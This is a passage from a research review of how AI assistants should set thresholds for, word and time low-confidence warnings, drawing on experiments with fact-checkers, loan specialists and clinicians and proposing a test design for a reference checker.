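The original setting passes the 7% test on average, but the stricter setting is worth more than twice as much. The original setting raises 155 extra flags, and only about 5% of them (8) are true, which is below 7%, so they do more harm than good.

### What people gain from seeing an AI's doubts

The formula treats the benefit of a warning as known. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how much people's accuracy improves when they see an unsure AI's assessment, which is close to that benefit.

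Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024, and the researchers had calibrated its probabilities. It had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and accurate probability estimates improved their chance of winning a $20 prize.

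In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. The researchers used their answers to estimate how accurate people are at each level of AI confidence:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | People's accuracy | Accuracy of following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 65% | 67% | 65% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure, but worse when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. In those ranges, they would have done better by copying it.

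The second stage compared five policies. In two of them, the AI classified the statements it was confident about, and people handled the rest.

| Who classified the statements | What people saw | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Only the share of all statements that were true (65%) | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
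| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the share of the remaining statements that were true (57%) | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its unsure assessments raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not significant. People were still useful, because the AI would have scored only 73.3% on its own.

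The first table shows why the unsure assessments added so little. Suppose that half of the unsure statements have a probability of 50% and the other half 65%. People who see these figures should be right 62% and 67% of the time, respectively, or 64.5% on average. People who see only the average of the two figures should be right about 64% of the time, so seeing the exact figures improves their accuracy by about half a percentage point. Hiding the difference between 24% and 81% would lower accuracy far more, because people are much more accurate at those levels than in the middle.

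The three-category policy succeeded for the same reason. Replacing a fine-grained score with a few categories is called *coarsening*. Here the categories covered probabilities below 40%, from 40% to 68%, and above 68%. Participants who saw the average for the category did as well as those who saw exact probabilities. The researchers deliberately used numbers instead of labels such as "uncertain", so the result does not show how people would respond to words or colours.

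### Effort and overconfidence in the fact-checking experiment

One possible reason to hide an AI's assessment is that people might stop checking for themselves. When people classified every statement, those who saw the AI's exact probabilities did check somewhat less. They reported using outside sources for 63% of statements, compared with 69% for those who saw none, and spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48.

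Most of this reduction came from confident assessments. Seeing a probability above 75% cut time spent by 7 seconds, while one between 25% and 75% cut it by only about 1 second. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort made people's own information noticeably worse only when the AI was confident that a statement was false. Lost effort was therefore a weak reason to hide the AI's uncertain assessments in this task.

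People's overconfidence in their own findings reduced accuracy more than their neglect of the AI did. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. In a simple model of how they combined the evidence, they gave their own information 1.6 times its proper weight and the AI's 0.8 times. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the neglect of the AI.

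Better models leave fewer doubtful cases. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, would classify 86.4% of the statements correctly with web access. Under the best division of labour, people would judge 14% of the statements, down from 46% with GPT-4o, and accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing the AI's probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83%. These are projections from the 2024 participants' behaviour, since nobody repeated the experiment with the new model.

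This doesn't mean an assistant can safely hide every doubt. In the experiment, both kinds of error counted equally, so the AI did best to classify a statement as true when it was 90% likely to be true. But if missing a falsehood is 20 times as bad as a needless check, as in the reference example, a 10% chance that the statement is false is worth a warning. The result therefore applies best when an AI is close to undecided, both kinds of error are about equally bad, and someone will check anyway.

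### A two-category signal for loan specialists

Coarsening did no harm in the fact-checking experiment, and in another it helped. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 American loan specialists to approve or deny real past applications. The specialists had 12 years of experience on average and earned $0.10 for each correct decision. Each judged ten applications under each of five conditions:

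| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.8% |
| The AI's exact probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The signal with a 50% cut-off beat the exact probability by 4 points, although it contained less information. Specialists also decided about 3 seconds faster with it. The other two cut-offs did no better than the exact probability, so the gain did not come from simplicity alone.

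The two-category signal worked because it hid how weak some of the AI's recommendations were. Specialists gave the AI too little weight, so one who disliked an application might reject it despite a repayment probability of 55%. The message "above 50%" covers everything from 51% to near certainty, so it seems like stronger support than "55%" and is more likely to change the specialist's mind. Specialists tended to follow the two-category signal unless their own view was extreme.

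A 50% cut-off was right because wrongly approving a loan and wrongly denying one were equally bad for the specialists. When one error is worse than the other, Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory puts the best cut-off near the point where someone who knew only the AI's score would switch between actions. For a reference checker, that is roughly the warning threshold derived above.

### Why the two experiments disagree

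The main difference is whether people had information the AI lacked. The loan model had all the application information the specialists saw, so their judgment added nothing useful. Following the AI every time would have given 82% accuracy, and any design that made specialists follow it more often was likely to help. The fact-checkers could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. They needed to know when the AI was unsure so they could rely on what they found instead.

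Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a two-category signal would also be best in their experiment if the aim were to make people follow the AI. But the experiments also differed in other ways. One used professionals and the other used members of the public, and people may read a message that an applicant is "above 50%" as a recommendation. No experiment has varied only how much information people have that the AI lacks.

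Grouping probabilities into categories also works better for some decisions than for others. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows that categories can fully correct for biased reasoning only if each one leads people to the right action and grouping the cases loses nothing of value. A single flag for every reference with at least a 7% chance of error can meet both conditions if the reader's only choice is whether to look the reference up. It fails if the reader might delete the reference without checking, since deleting it could be reasonable at a 95% chance of error but not at 7%.

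When starting a check takes effort, the most useful information tells people whether to start. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) derives this for an algorithm whose user can pay for a closer review. The best advice focuses on whether suspicion is high enough to make a review worthwhile and leaves out finer distinctions. By this reasoning, an editor who will look up any reference with at least a 7% chance of error gains little from learning whether the chance is 20% or 30%.

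### When the AI tells people that it has no answer

An unsure assistant can hold back its assessment and tell the user it is doing so. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking people to look for animals in 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, all of them difficult for the AI. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's prediction, a message that the AI had deferred to them, both, or neither. They were most accurate when they saw only the message.

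The message may have encouraged people to look harder. The benefit of hiding the predictions is less surprising, because the researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was correct on half of them. Its predictions were therefore useless as evidence in this set and could only mislead people. Unsure but informative predictions might have helped.

Withholding predictions had a worse side effect in medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them. An AI scored each condition separately. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced its wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you".

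On the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its scores. Hiding the scores restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message missed needed treatments more often than clinicians who worked without AI. The increase was largest among those who had never used AI in their practice.

Everyone in this group had first confirmed that a withheld score was no evidence of whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken a missing score as a sign that nothing was wrong, or paid more attention to the conditions with visible scores. The experiment did not test either explanation. The researchers also gave silence an unrealistic advantage by using the correct diagnoses, which a real assistant would not have, to decide which scores to hide.

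One difference between the two experiments may explain their results. In the wildlife experiment, there was one question about each photograph, so the message could only mean that the person had to answer it. In the medical experiment, there were three questions about each patient, and clinicians could see answers to some of them. A reference checker that marks some parts of a reference and leaves others blank is closer to the medical experiment.

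### Occasional silence and later advice

Silence can also affect how people respond the next time the AI gives advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Some participants always received advice. Others learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

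The researchers analysed 455 participants and counted how often they switched to the AI's recommendation on those last two decisions:

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial expertise | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The two groups' responses differed to a statistically significant degree, but the fall among less confident participants was not significant by itself. Self-rated expertise mattered here, but accuracy on the first answers did not.

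Withholding some advice seems to have kept self-rated experts from accepting fewer of the AI's corrections over time. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted the correction 57% of the time at first and 41% later. Among those whose AI was sometimes silent, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that evaluating constant advice is tiring. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, but the estimated effect of lower effort on acceptance was only about 2 points, so most of the 15-point difference needs another explanation.

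The AI's advice was always sound, and the researchers withheld it at random, so the benefit to the self-rated experts did not come from removing bad advice. An assistant that drops its weakest warnings could also help users by raising the average quality of the warnings they see, but this experiment did not test that. The experiment also lasted only about 15 minutes and used advice instead of warnings.

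### The case against silence

For severe harms, the threshold can be so low that almost any suspicion is worth mentioning. Suppose a missed drug interaction would do 10,000 points of harm, a false warning does 5, and the attention a warning takes counts as another 2. The threshold is then about 0.07%, or one in 1,400. If cases without a warning carry a risk above that threshold, even the best cut-off is not enough, and someone should check every case.

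Experiments on alarms give some support for accepting extra false warnings. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* concludes that systems prone to missing problems appear to harm performance. In the experiment, a setting that produced four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. This finding concerns people who are busy with something else and may need an alarm to notice a problem at all.

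Another objection is that the information belongs to the person making the decision. A developer who sets the cut-off has to guess how much each error matters to the user. A wrong page number may be a nuisance in a letter but embarrassing in a court filing, and a lawyer may reasonably object if the software detected the problem but didn't report it.

However, a right to information does not oblige people to read all of it. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let their loan specialists choose, 69 wanted the exact probability, 45 preferred a two-category signal and 35 wanted no AI help. Those who chose the two-category signal were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of their 10-cent bonus per case for it. An assistant could respect the preferences of people who want more detail and people who want less by leaving weak suspicions out of the main text but making them available to anyone who looks.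 It should not answer "no" when a user asks directly whether it has any doubts.

Users may also read silence as approval. Some reassurance is justified, but how much depends on the cut-off for flagging. An unflagged reference has about a 0.5% chance of being faulty at the reference checker's original setting and about 1.3% at the stricter one, which misses more errors. A reader unaware that the developers changed the setting may trust unflagged references as much as before, although these are now about two and a half times as likely to be faulty.

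If silence makes readers skip checks they would have made without the tool, a warning prevents more harm than it otherwise would. This raises B, the benefit of a warning compared with silence in the formula, and so lowers the cut-off. Raising B from 100 to 150, for example, lowers the cut-off from about 7% to 4.5%. The original setting's extra flags, which are right about 5% of the time, would then be worth showing after all.

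An assistant can reduce the false reassurance without showing more warnings if users can tell "checked and found nothing" from "not checked" and "unsure". But the medical experiment shows that an explanation may not be enough to stop people from taking silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Warnings on request and adjustable cut-offs

Showing weak warnings only on request saves attention and lets people form their own view first. It may also select for people who will act on the warnings, as it seemed to in the lie-detection experiment. That selection is useful if the warnings are good but risky if they are mostly wrong.

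The larger weakness of waiting to be asked is that people must already suspect a problem. A reader who thinks a reference looks fine has little reason to ask, and may be the one who most needs the warning. Waiting therefore works better for minor doubts than for rare, serious ones.

Users could also set the cut-off themselves. They often know more than the developer about the consequences of each error, but Meyer and Sheridan, in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, point out that control helps only if users have the relevant information and can adjust the setting correctly. The loan specialists' choices suggest that this is difficult. Many wanted a cut-off above 50%, although the payment rule made 50% the best choice. Half of those who earned the most with a two-category signal chose the exact probability instead.

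Users learn more from experience about false warnings than about missed problems. They see every false flag, but at the reference checker's original setting they would have to look up about 200 unflagged references to find one missed error. Someone who adjusts the cut-off by experience is therefore likely to keep raising it, because they will notice the drop in false flags but not the extra missed errors.

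Software could set the cut-off from each person's past decisions instead. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing among their three cut-offs for each loan specialist would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, though they did not test this. Personalizing the cut-off requires a record of which decisions turned out to be right, which banks have for the loans they approve but few editors have for references.

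Users may find it easier to say how much checking they would accept than to choose a probability. An editor may have no idea whether 7% or 11% is the right cut-off, but can probably say how many sound references they would look up to catch one faulty one. If the answer is 14, the assistant should warn when the chance of an error is at least 1 in 15, or about 7%. The developers can then use references that someone has already checked to show how many errors the tool would miss at that setting.

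## How should a low-confidence warning be worded and timed?

Once a doubt is worth mentioning, an assistant's developers still have to decide how to word the warning and when to show it. Suppose the reference checker's flags are right 15% of the time, in briefs where 2% of references are faulty. Such a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 8.6, and 15% is well above the 7% threshold for showing a warning in the earlier example. Ideally, readers would put the chance of an error at about 15% and look the reference up. If the warning is badly presented, they could delete the reference without checking it, or ignore the flag.

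Most experiments on wording test ordinary AI answers and advice, and few test warnings that are usually wrong. Hedges are a partial exception, because "I'm not sure, but the answer is yes" warns readers that the answer may be wrong. But when an assistant hedges a warning about a reader's own work, the hedge casts doubt on the warning and could make the reader check that work less.

### Hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems").

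| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with a first-person hedge | 75% | 73% |
| AI answers, half with a general hedge | 78% | 68% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 points, even though the researchers had placed them at random and hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges probably helped by making people trust an unreliable system less. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who saw first-person hedges on other answers were right about 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw hedges. With a more accurate system, the same general distrust could do harm.

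The evidence is thin for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person hedges work better than general ones. Only first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges in agreement and accuracy, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. People were less willing to use the system again with first-person hedges (averaging 2.9 out of 5) than with general ones (3.4). Microsoft's guide for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, suggests first-person hedges but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's users.

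People also spent more time on questions with a general hedge (2.2 minutes) than on those without one (1.8 minutes). When the hedges were in the first person, people did their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A weak warning should prompt this kind of extra checking.

A hedge on a correct answer can lead people to reject that answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares hedges placed only on wrong answers with hedges that were right 69% of the time. The first kind cut acceptance of wrong answers from 59% to 34% and barely affected acceptance of correct ones. The less precise hedges cut acceptance of correct answers from 87% to 49%, while the drop in acceptance of wrong answers, from 57% to 41%, was not significant.

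By these figures, if the less precise hedges appeared on 100 answers, 69 of them wrong, they would stop people from accepting about 11 wrong answers and 12 correct ones. Without the hedges, people could tell the two apart fairly well, accepting correct answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With the hedges, that gap shrank to 8 points, so people seem to have relied on the hedge instead of their own judgment. If only 15% of the hedged answers were wrong, the hedges would fall on correct answers far more often.

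In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study, how often people relied on an answer depended heavily on its opening phrase: 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the listed figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the order of similar phrases may be due to chance. But the drop from 52% to 4% is too large to be chance, and it suggests that people mostly disregard what follows a strong hedge. If readers treat warnings the same way, "I'm not sure, but this may be wrong" would lead them to ignore a suspicion that is worth checking.

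Hedges are most useful when they vary with the system's real confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), people estimated the chance that a language model's answer was correct. With the models' usual explanations, they rated a correct answer above a wrong one only about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time.

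The researchers then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's ratings rose with the stated confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because few people knew enough to replace an answer they doubted. Hedges that better match the model's confidence might help more with references, because a reader who doubts a reference can look it up.

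A hedge loses its value if the assistant uses it everywhere. If an assistant hedges 50% of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones, a hedge has a likelihood ratio of 10. If it hedges 90% of the wrong ones and 60% of the correct ones, the ratio falls to 1.5, even with the same wording. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes appears with every answer, so its ratio is 1. In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, planners who saw such a notice still tended to miss the gap in the AI's plan.

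### Percentages and frequencies

Unlike "I'm not sure", a number can distinguish a 15% suspicion from a 40% one. Developers can also choose words to match numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this using a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which gives the average numerical meaning of 35 phrases from "impossible" to "definite". But people differ widely in what they mean by such phrases, so one that means 15% on average will mean something else to many readers.

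Percentages have a similar problem, because people disagree about what they measure. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about confidence labels on a chatbot's answers. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

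The same researchers ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Each group saw the answer with a confidence label, a percentage, other signs of confidence or sources, or nothing extra. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the indicator.

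A frequency, such as "about 15 of 100 such warnings are right", removes much of the ambiguity because it specifies what is being counted. It also already accounts for the base rate, so the reader has nothing to calculate. In the 1990s, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solved base-rate problems more often when given counts instead of percentages. Those participants had to work out the answer from the counts, whereas a frequency warning already contains it, so applying the finding to AI warnings is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

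Like any calibrated figure, the count has to come from cases like the reader's own. It also describes flags in general, so a reader who has seen something relevant in this reference should adjust the 15% estimate.

### Error rates and graded alarms

Developers often disclose a system's accuracy, which can be very misleading when problems are rare. The first section described a system that classified 95% of all cases correctly, mostly by leaving sound ones unflagged, even though only 15% of its flags were right. A reader told that this system is "95% accurate" could easily conclude that a flagged case is 95% likely to be a real problem. The share of flags that turn out to be right is more useful to show beside a flag.

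Some of the evidence on known error rates comes from weak warnings. In the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants knew how often alarms were right, and they usually checked even the least reliable ones when a check was quick. But every participant had this information, so the experiments could not measure the effect of disclosing it. Kovach and colleagues compared informed and uninformed participants and found little difference.

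Graded alarms use two or more levels, so people can save their attention for the stronger ones. The original reference checker could have used two levels, because the flags that also passed the stricter setting were nearly three times as likely to be right as the other flags.

The closest test is the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which three levels of probability worked as well as exact figures. Their levels were numerical and their AI was usually right, so applying the result to graded alarms for rare problems is an extrapolation. Even in the stronger of the reference checker's two groups, 86% of warnings are false alarms, so a label such as "high risk" would wrongly suggest that an error is likely. "Check first" and "check if you have time" would describe the levels without implying this.

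### Evidence that the reader can check

An assistant can show the evidence that prompted its warning instead of describing its confidence. If the evidence is easy to judge, readers don't have to decide how much to trust the assistant.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 people and eight claims. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. They had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third only a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty.

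Almost two-thirds of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. By contrast, Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

People used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. The stated certainty cannot have helped them tell the two apart, because the researchers chose the claims so that half the verdicts were right at both high and low certainty. The documents are the most likely reason for the difference, but every group had access to them, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would have done without them.

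Low certainty still made people less likely to use the AI's verdicts. They used 47% of those with a certainty below 50%, and 63% of the others. Their confidence in their own decisions fell only slightly, from about 5.9 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale, and the type of explanation made no difference to it. Someone can be quite sure that an uncertain verdict needs more research, so this small fall does not mean that people ignored the low certainty. The certainty figure was also hard to interpret, because it was calculated from how evenly the model's probabilities were spread over the possible verdicts. "31% certainty" did not mean a 31% chance of being right.

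The uncertainty explanations came closest in this experiment to giving reasons for and against, because they listed passages that supported the verdict and passages that conflicted with it. In theory, this should keep readers from settling on the assistant's suspicion too early. People who saw these explanations used 32% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39% for those given ordinary explanations and 36% for those given none, but the differences were not significant. Some participants found the two-sided explanations contradictory and confusing.

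Explanations also led some people to read less. Among people with no real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the other groups. Reading less did no visible harm here, but it could if the explanation were wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reprints the experiment, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be clear and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision.

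Length alone makes an explanation more persuasive. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, short ones, and bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is A". People thought answers with longer explanations were more likely to be correct, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Three paragraphs of reasons for doubting a reference could therefore make a 15% suspicion read like a finding. It is safer for a warning to give one fact that the reader can verify than several that only sound relevant.

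Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easy it makes the AI's answer to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of this research, describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For a warning about a reference, a picture of the journal's contents page with the right line marked would probably meet that condition, but a paragraph about citation patterns would not.

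### Asking for a judgment first

A warning can change how a reader sees a case. One way to prevent this is to show the warning only after the reader has recorded a judgment. The reader then has to look for problems without help and can compare the warning with their own independent judgment.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other forms of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they see an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a good substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a percentage when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see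 the suggestion.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them more than three times as likely to succeed when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference. Judging from the averages, people in the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, finding the ingredient in about 67% of those meals instead of 72%. Forcing might help more with weak warnings, because they are usually wrong, but that is another extrapolation, since this AI was usually right.

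The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than a short wait. Showing the AI's confidence as a percentage was no better than showing the explanation alone.

People found the forcing designs more complex. The benefit was mostly limited to participants who enjoy effortful thinking, and those participants liked the designs less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, describes the same trade-off and adds that too much friction can lower both performance and trust. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and none of the three forcing methods tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

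Asking for a judgment before each warning is difficult when problems are rare. Recording a judgment on each of 1,000 references would take almost three hours at ten seconds each. Asking only about references the assistant is about to flag would be quicker, but readers would soon learn that the question signals a flag. The assistant could also ask about some unflagged references. Judging first is easier to justify where people already examine every case, as radiologists do with mammograms.

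### When a calibrated number misleads

Even a calibrated probability can be wrong for the cases a particular reader finds suspicious. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that in some situations no sensible way of using calibrated probabilities leads to the best decisions. By "sensible" they mean that a person never becomes less inclined to act when the AI's probability, or their own, is higher.

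Here is an example with 200 references. The assistant gives half of them a 10% chance of being faulty and half a 30% chance, and both figures are calibrated:

| | Assistant gives 10% | Assistant gives 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Looks fine to the editor | 2 of 90 faulty (2%) | 1 of 10 faulty (10%) |
| Looks odd to the editor | 8 of 10 faulty (80%) | 29 of 90 faulty (32%) |

This could happen if the assistant reacts to unusual formatting, which also looks odd to the editor but is often harmless. When a reference looks odd to the editor and the assistant marks it only 10%, the editor has probably noticed something the assistant can't detect, such as a journal that doesn't exist. An editor who wants to delete references that are more likely faulty than not should therefore delete the odd-looking ones marked 10% and keep the odd-looking ones marked 30%, although hardly any editor would think to use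 the numbers that way.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence *human-aligned* when this reversal does not occur, meaning that a higher number never goes with a lower chance once the person's own confidence is taken into account. Calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence is one way to achieve this. In the example, the assistant would display 80% and 32% for the two groups of odd-looking references. It would need the editor's opinion first, which is another reason to ask for a judgment before showing a warning.

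In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea in a card game with 703 participants. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for three groups, but the researchers varied which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards tended to mislead people in the same direction as the AI's probability. If the AI's probability of red was too low for that pile, people also saw too few red cards.

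People won or lost one point on each guess. In games where their first guesses were poor, the better-aligned groups gained at least 0.15 more on the researchers' measure of success, but part of this may reflect the different cards they saw. A fourth group allows a fairer comparison, because it saw cards chosen in the same way as the least aligned group's but received probabilities that the researchers had recalibrated to people's own confidence. Its estimated gain was only 0.02, with strong evidence for it in one of the two categories of games and weak evidence in the other.

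Few developers will have enough data to recalibrate a warning for each level of a reader's confidence. It is simpler to show what the warning is based on. If the editor can see that the assistant reacted only to the formatting, they can work out that its 10% is little help in judging a journal they have never heard of.

### One warning in four versions

All four of these warnings present the same signal, a flag that is right 15% of the time:

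| Version | Wording | Likely response | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare flag | "Possible error in this reference." | Estimates vary widely; many readers stop responding after repeated false flags | Alarms that were usually wrong, and experiments on belief with stronger signals |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but this reference may contain an error." | A lower estimate than with the bare flag; some readers dismiss the warning | Hedges on an AI's own answers |
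| Frequency | "About 15 of 100 references flagged like this contain an error." | Estimates near 15%; most readers check if it is quick | Alarms with known precision, some of them usually wrong |
| Evidence and next step | "The volume number looks high for 2011. Compare it with the contents page below." | Most readers check the volume number, but may miss other errors | Ordinary AI fact checks with documents one click away |

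Readers' response to the bare flag is the hardest to predict. The function that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card experiment implies that a reader who starts at 2% would move to about 9%. If readers instead take the flag to mean "more likely faulty than not", as some participants did with messages about faces, they could end up near 29%. The hedge should lower that estimate, but its wording gives readers no reason to settle on 15%.

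Only the frequency version states the correct chance of an error. Judging by the mock jurors' verdicts, it should also make people less likely to blame a reader who ignores a flag that turns out to be true. But readers may take "15 of 100" as permission to skip the check. Some may also look up only about 15% of the flagged references, as people who match probabilities do, and so miss most of the errors.

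The fourth version gives the reader something useful to check, and a successful check settles the question whatever the reader believed beforehand. But it leaves out how often such suspicions are right. The doctors' probability estimates for named diagnoses showed that a specific suspicion can also sound stronger than a vague one. A reader who cannot open the contents page might therefore be more likely to delete the reference than one who had seen how often such suspicions are right.

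On present evidence, the best choice is to combine the last two: "About 15 of 100 references flagged like this contain an error. The volume number looks high for 2011. Compare it with the contents page below." No experiment has tested this combination on rare faults. Studies of alarms that were usually wrong give some support for stating how often flags are right, but the support for showing checkable evidence comes entirely from studies of ordinary AI verdicts. The warning can leave out the first-person hedge because the frequency expresses the same doubt more exactly.

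Even with this version, a reader who spends 15 seconds on each check would need 25 minutes to go through 100 flags and find 15 errors. Making the reader record a judgment first would take longer still, so it is best kept for cases where a mistake would be serious and the reader would examine the evidence anyway.

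## How can a way of presenting warnings be tested?

To test a warning that gives both its success rate and a fact to check, researchers need to know how often such warnings are right, what readers believed before seeing them, and what readers would have found without them. An experiment with the reference checker can provide all three.

### References with known errors

The researchers collect 1,000 references, compare each one with the original journal and correct any mistakes. They then plant one error in each of 50 references, which makes the base rate 5%. The earlier examples used a base rate of 2%, but at that rate each participant would see too few errors.

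The first check matters because "known" answers can be wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 50 statements from their fact-checking database, they disagreed with the recorded answer on three and had too little information to judge another three. If three in every 50 of the 950 supposedly sound references were faulty, they would contain 57 hidden errors, more than the researchers planted.

A lottery then flags 30 of the 50 faulty references and 170 of the 950 sound ones, so the flags are right 15% of the time and have a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. An unflagged reference has a 2.5% chance of being faulty.

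The flags come from a lottery, so they do not overlap with what readers notice for themselves, but this makes the test less realistic. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and criticised the use of simulated AI in seven of them. A trial in a real office can test the warnings under more realistic conditions.

Each participant judges a random selection of 40 references. On average, eight of these have a flag and two are faulty. Everyone learns at the start that about 5 in 100 references contain an error. For each reference, the participant:

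1. gives the chance that it contains an error;
2. sees the warning, if there is one, and gives the chance again;
3. can open the journal's contents page, which settles the question;
4. keeps the reference, marks it as faulty or answers "I can't tell".

Participants can open at most 15 contents pages. A participant who opened 15 at random would find 37.5% of the errors, while one who opened all eight flagged pages and seven others would find about 69%.

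### Five groups of readers

The researchers assign participants to five groups at random:

| Group | What participants see | First belief? |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | The reference alone | Yes |
| Bare flag | "Possible error in this reference." | Yes |
| Revised warning | The success rate (15 of 100), one doubtful detail and a link to the contents page | Yes |
| Random flag | The words of the bare flag, on references picked without regard to errors | Yes |
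| Revised warning, no first question | The same as the revised warning | No |

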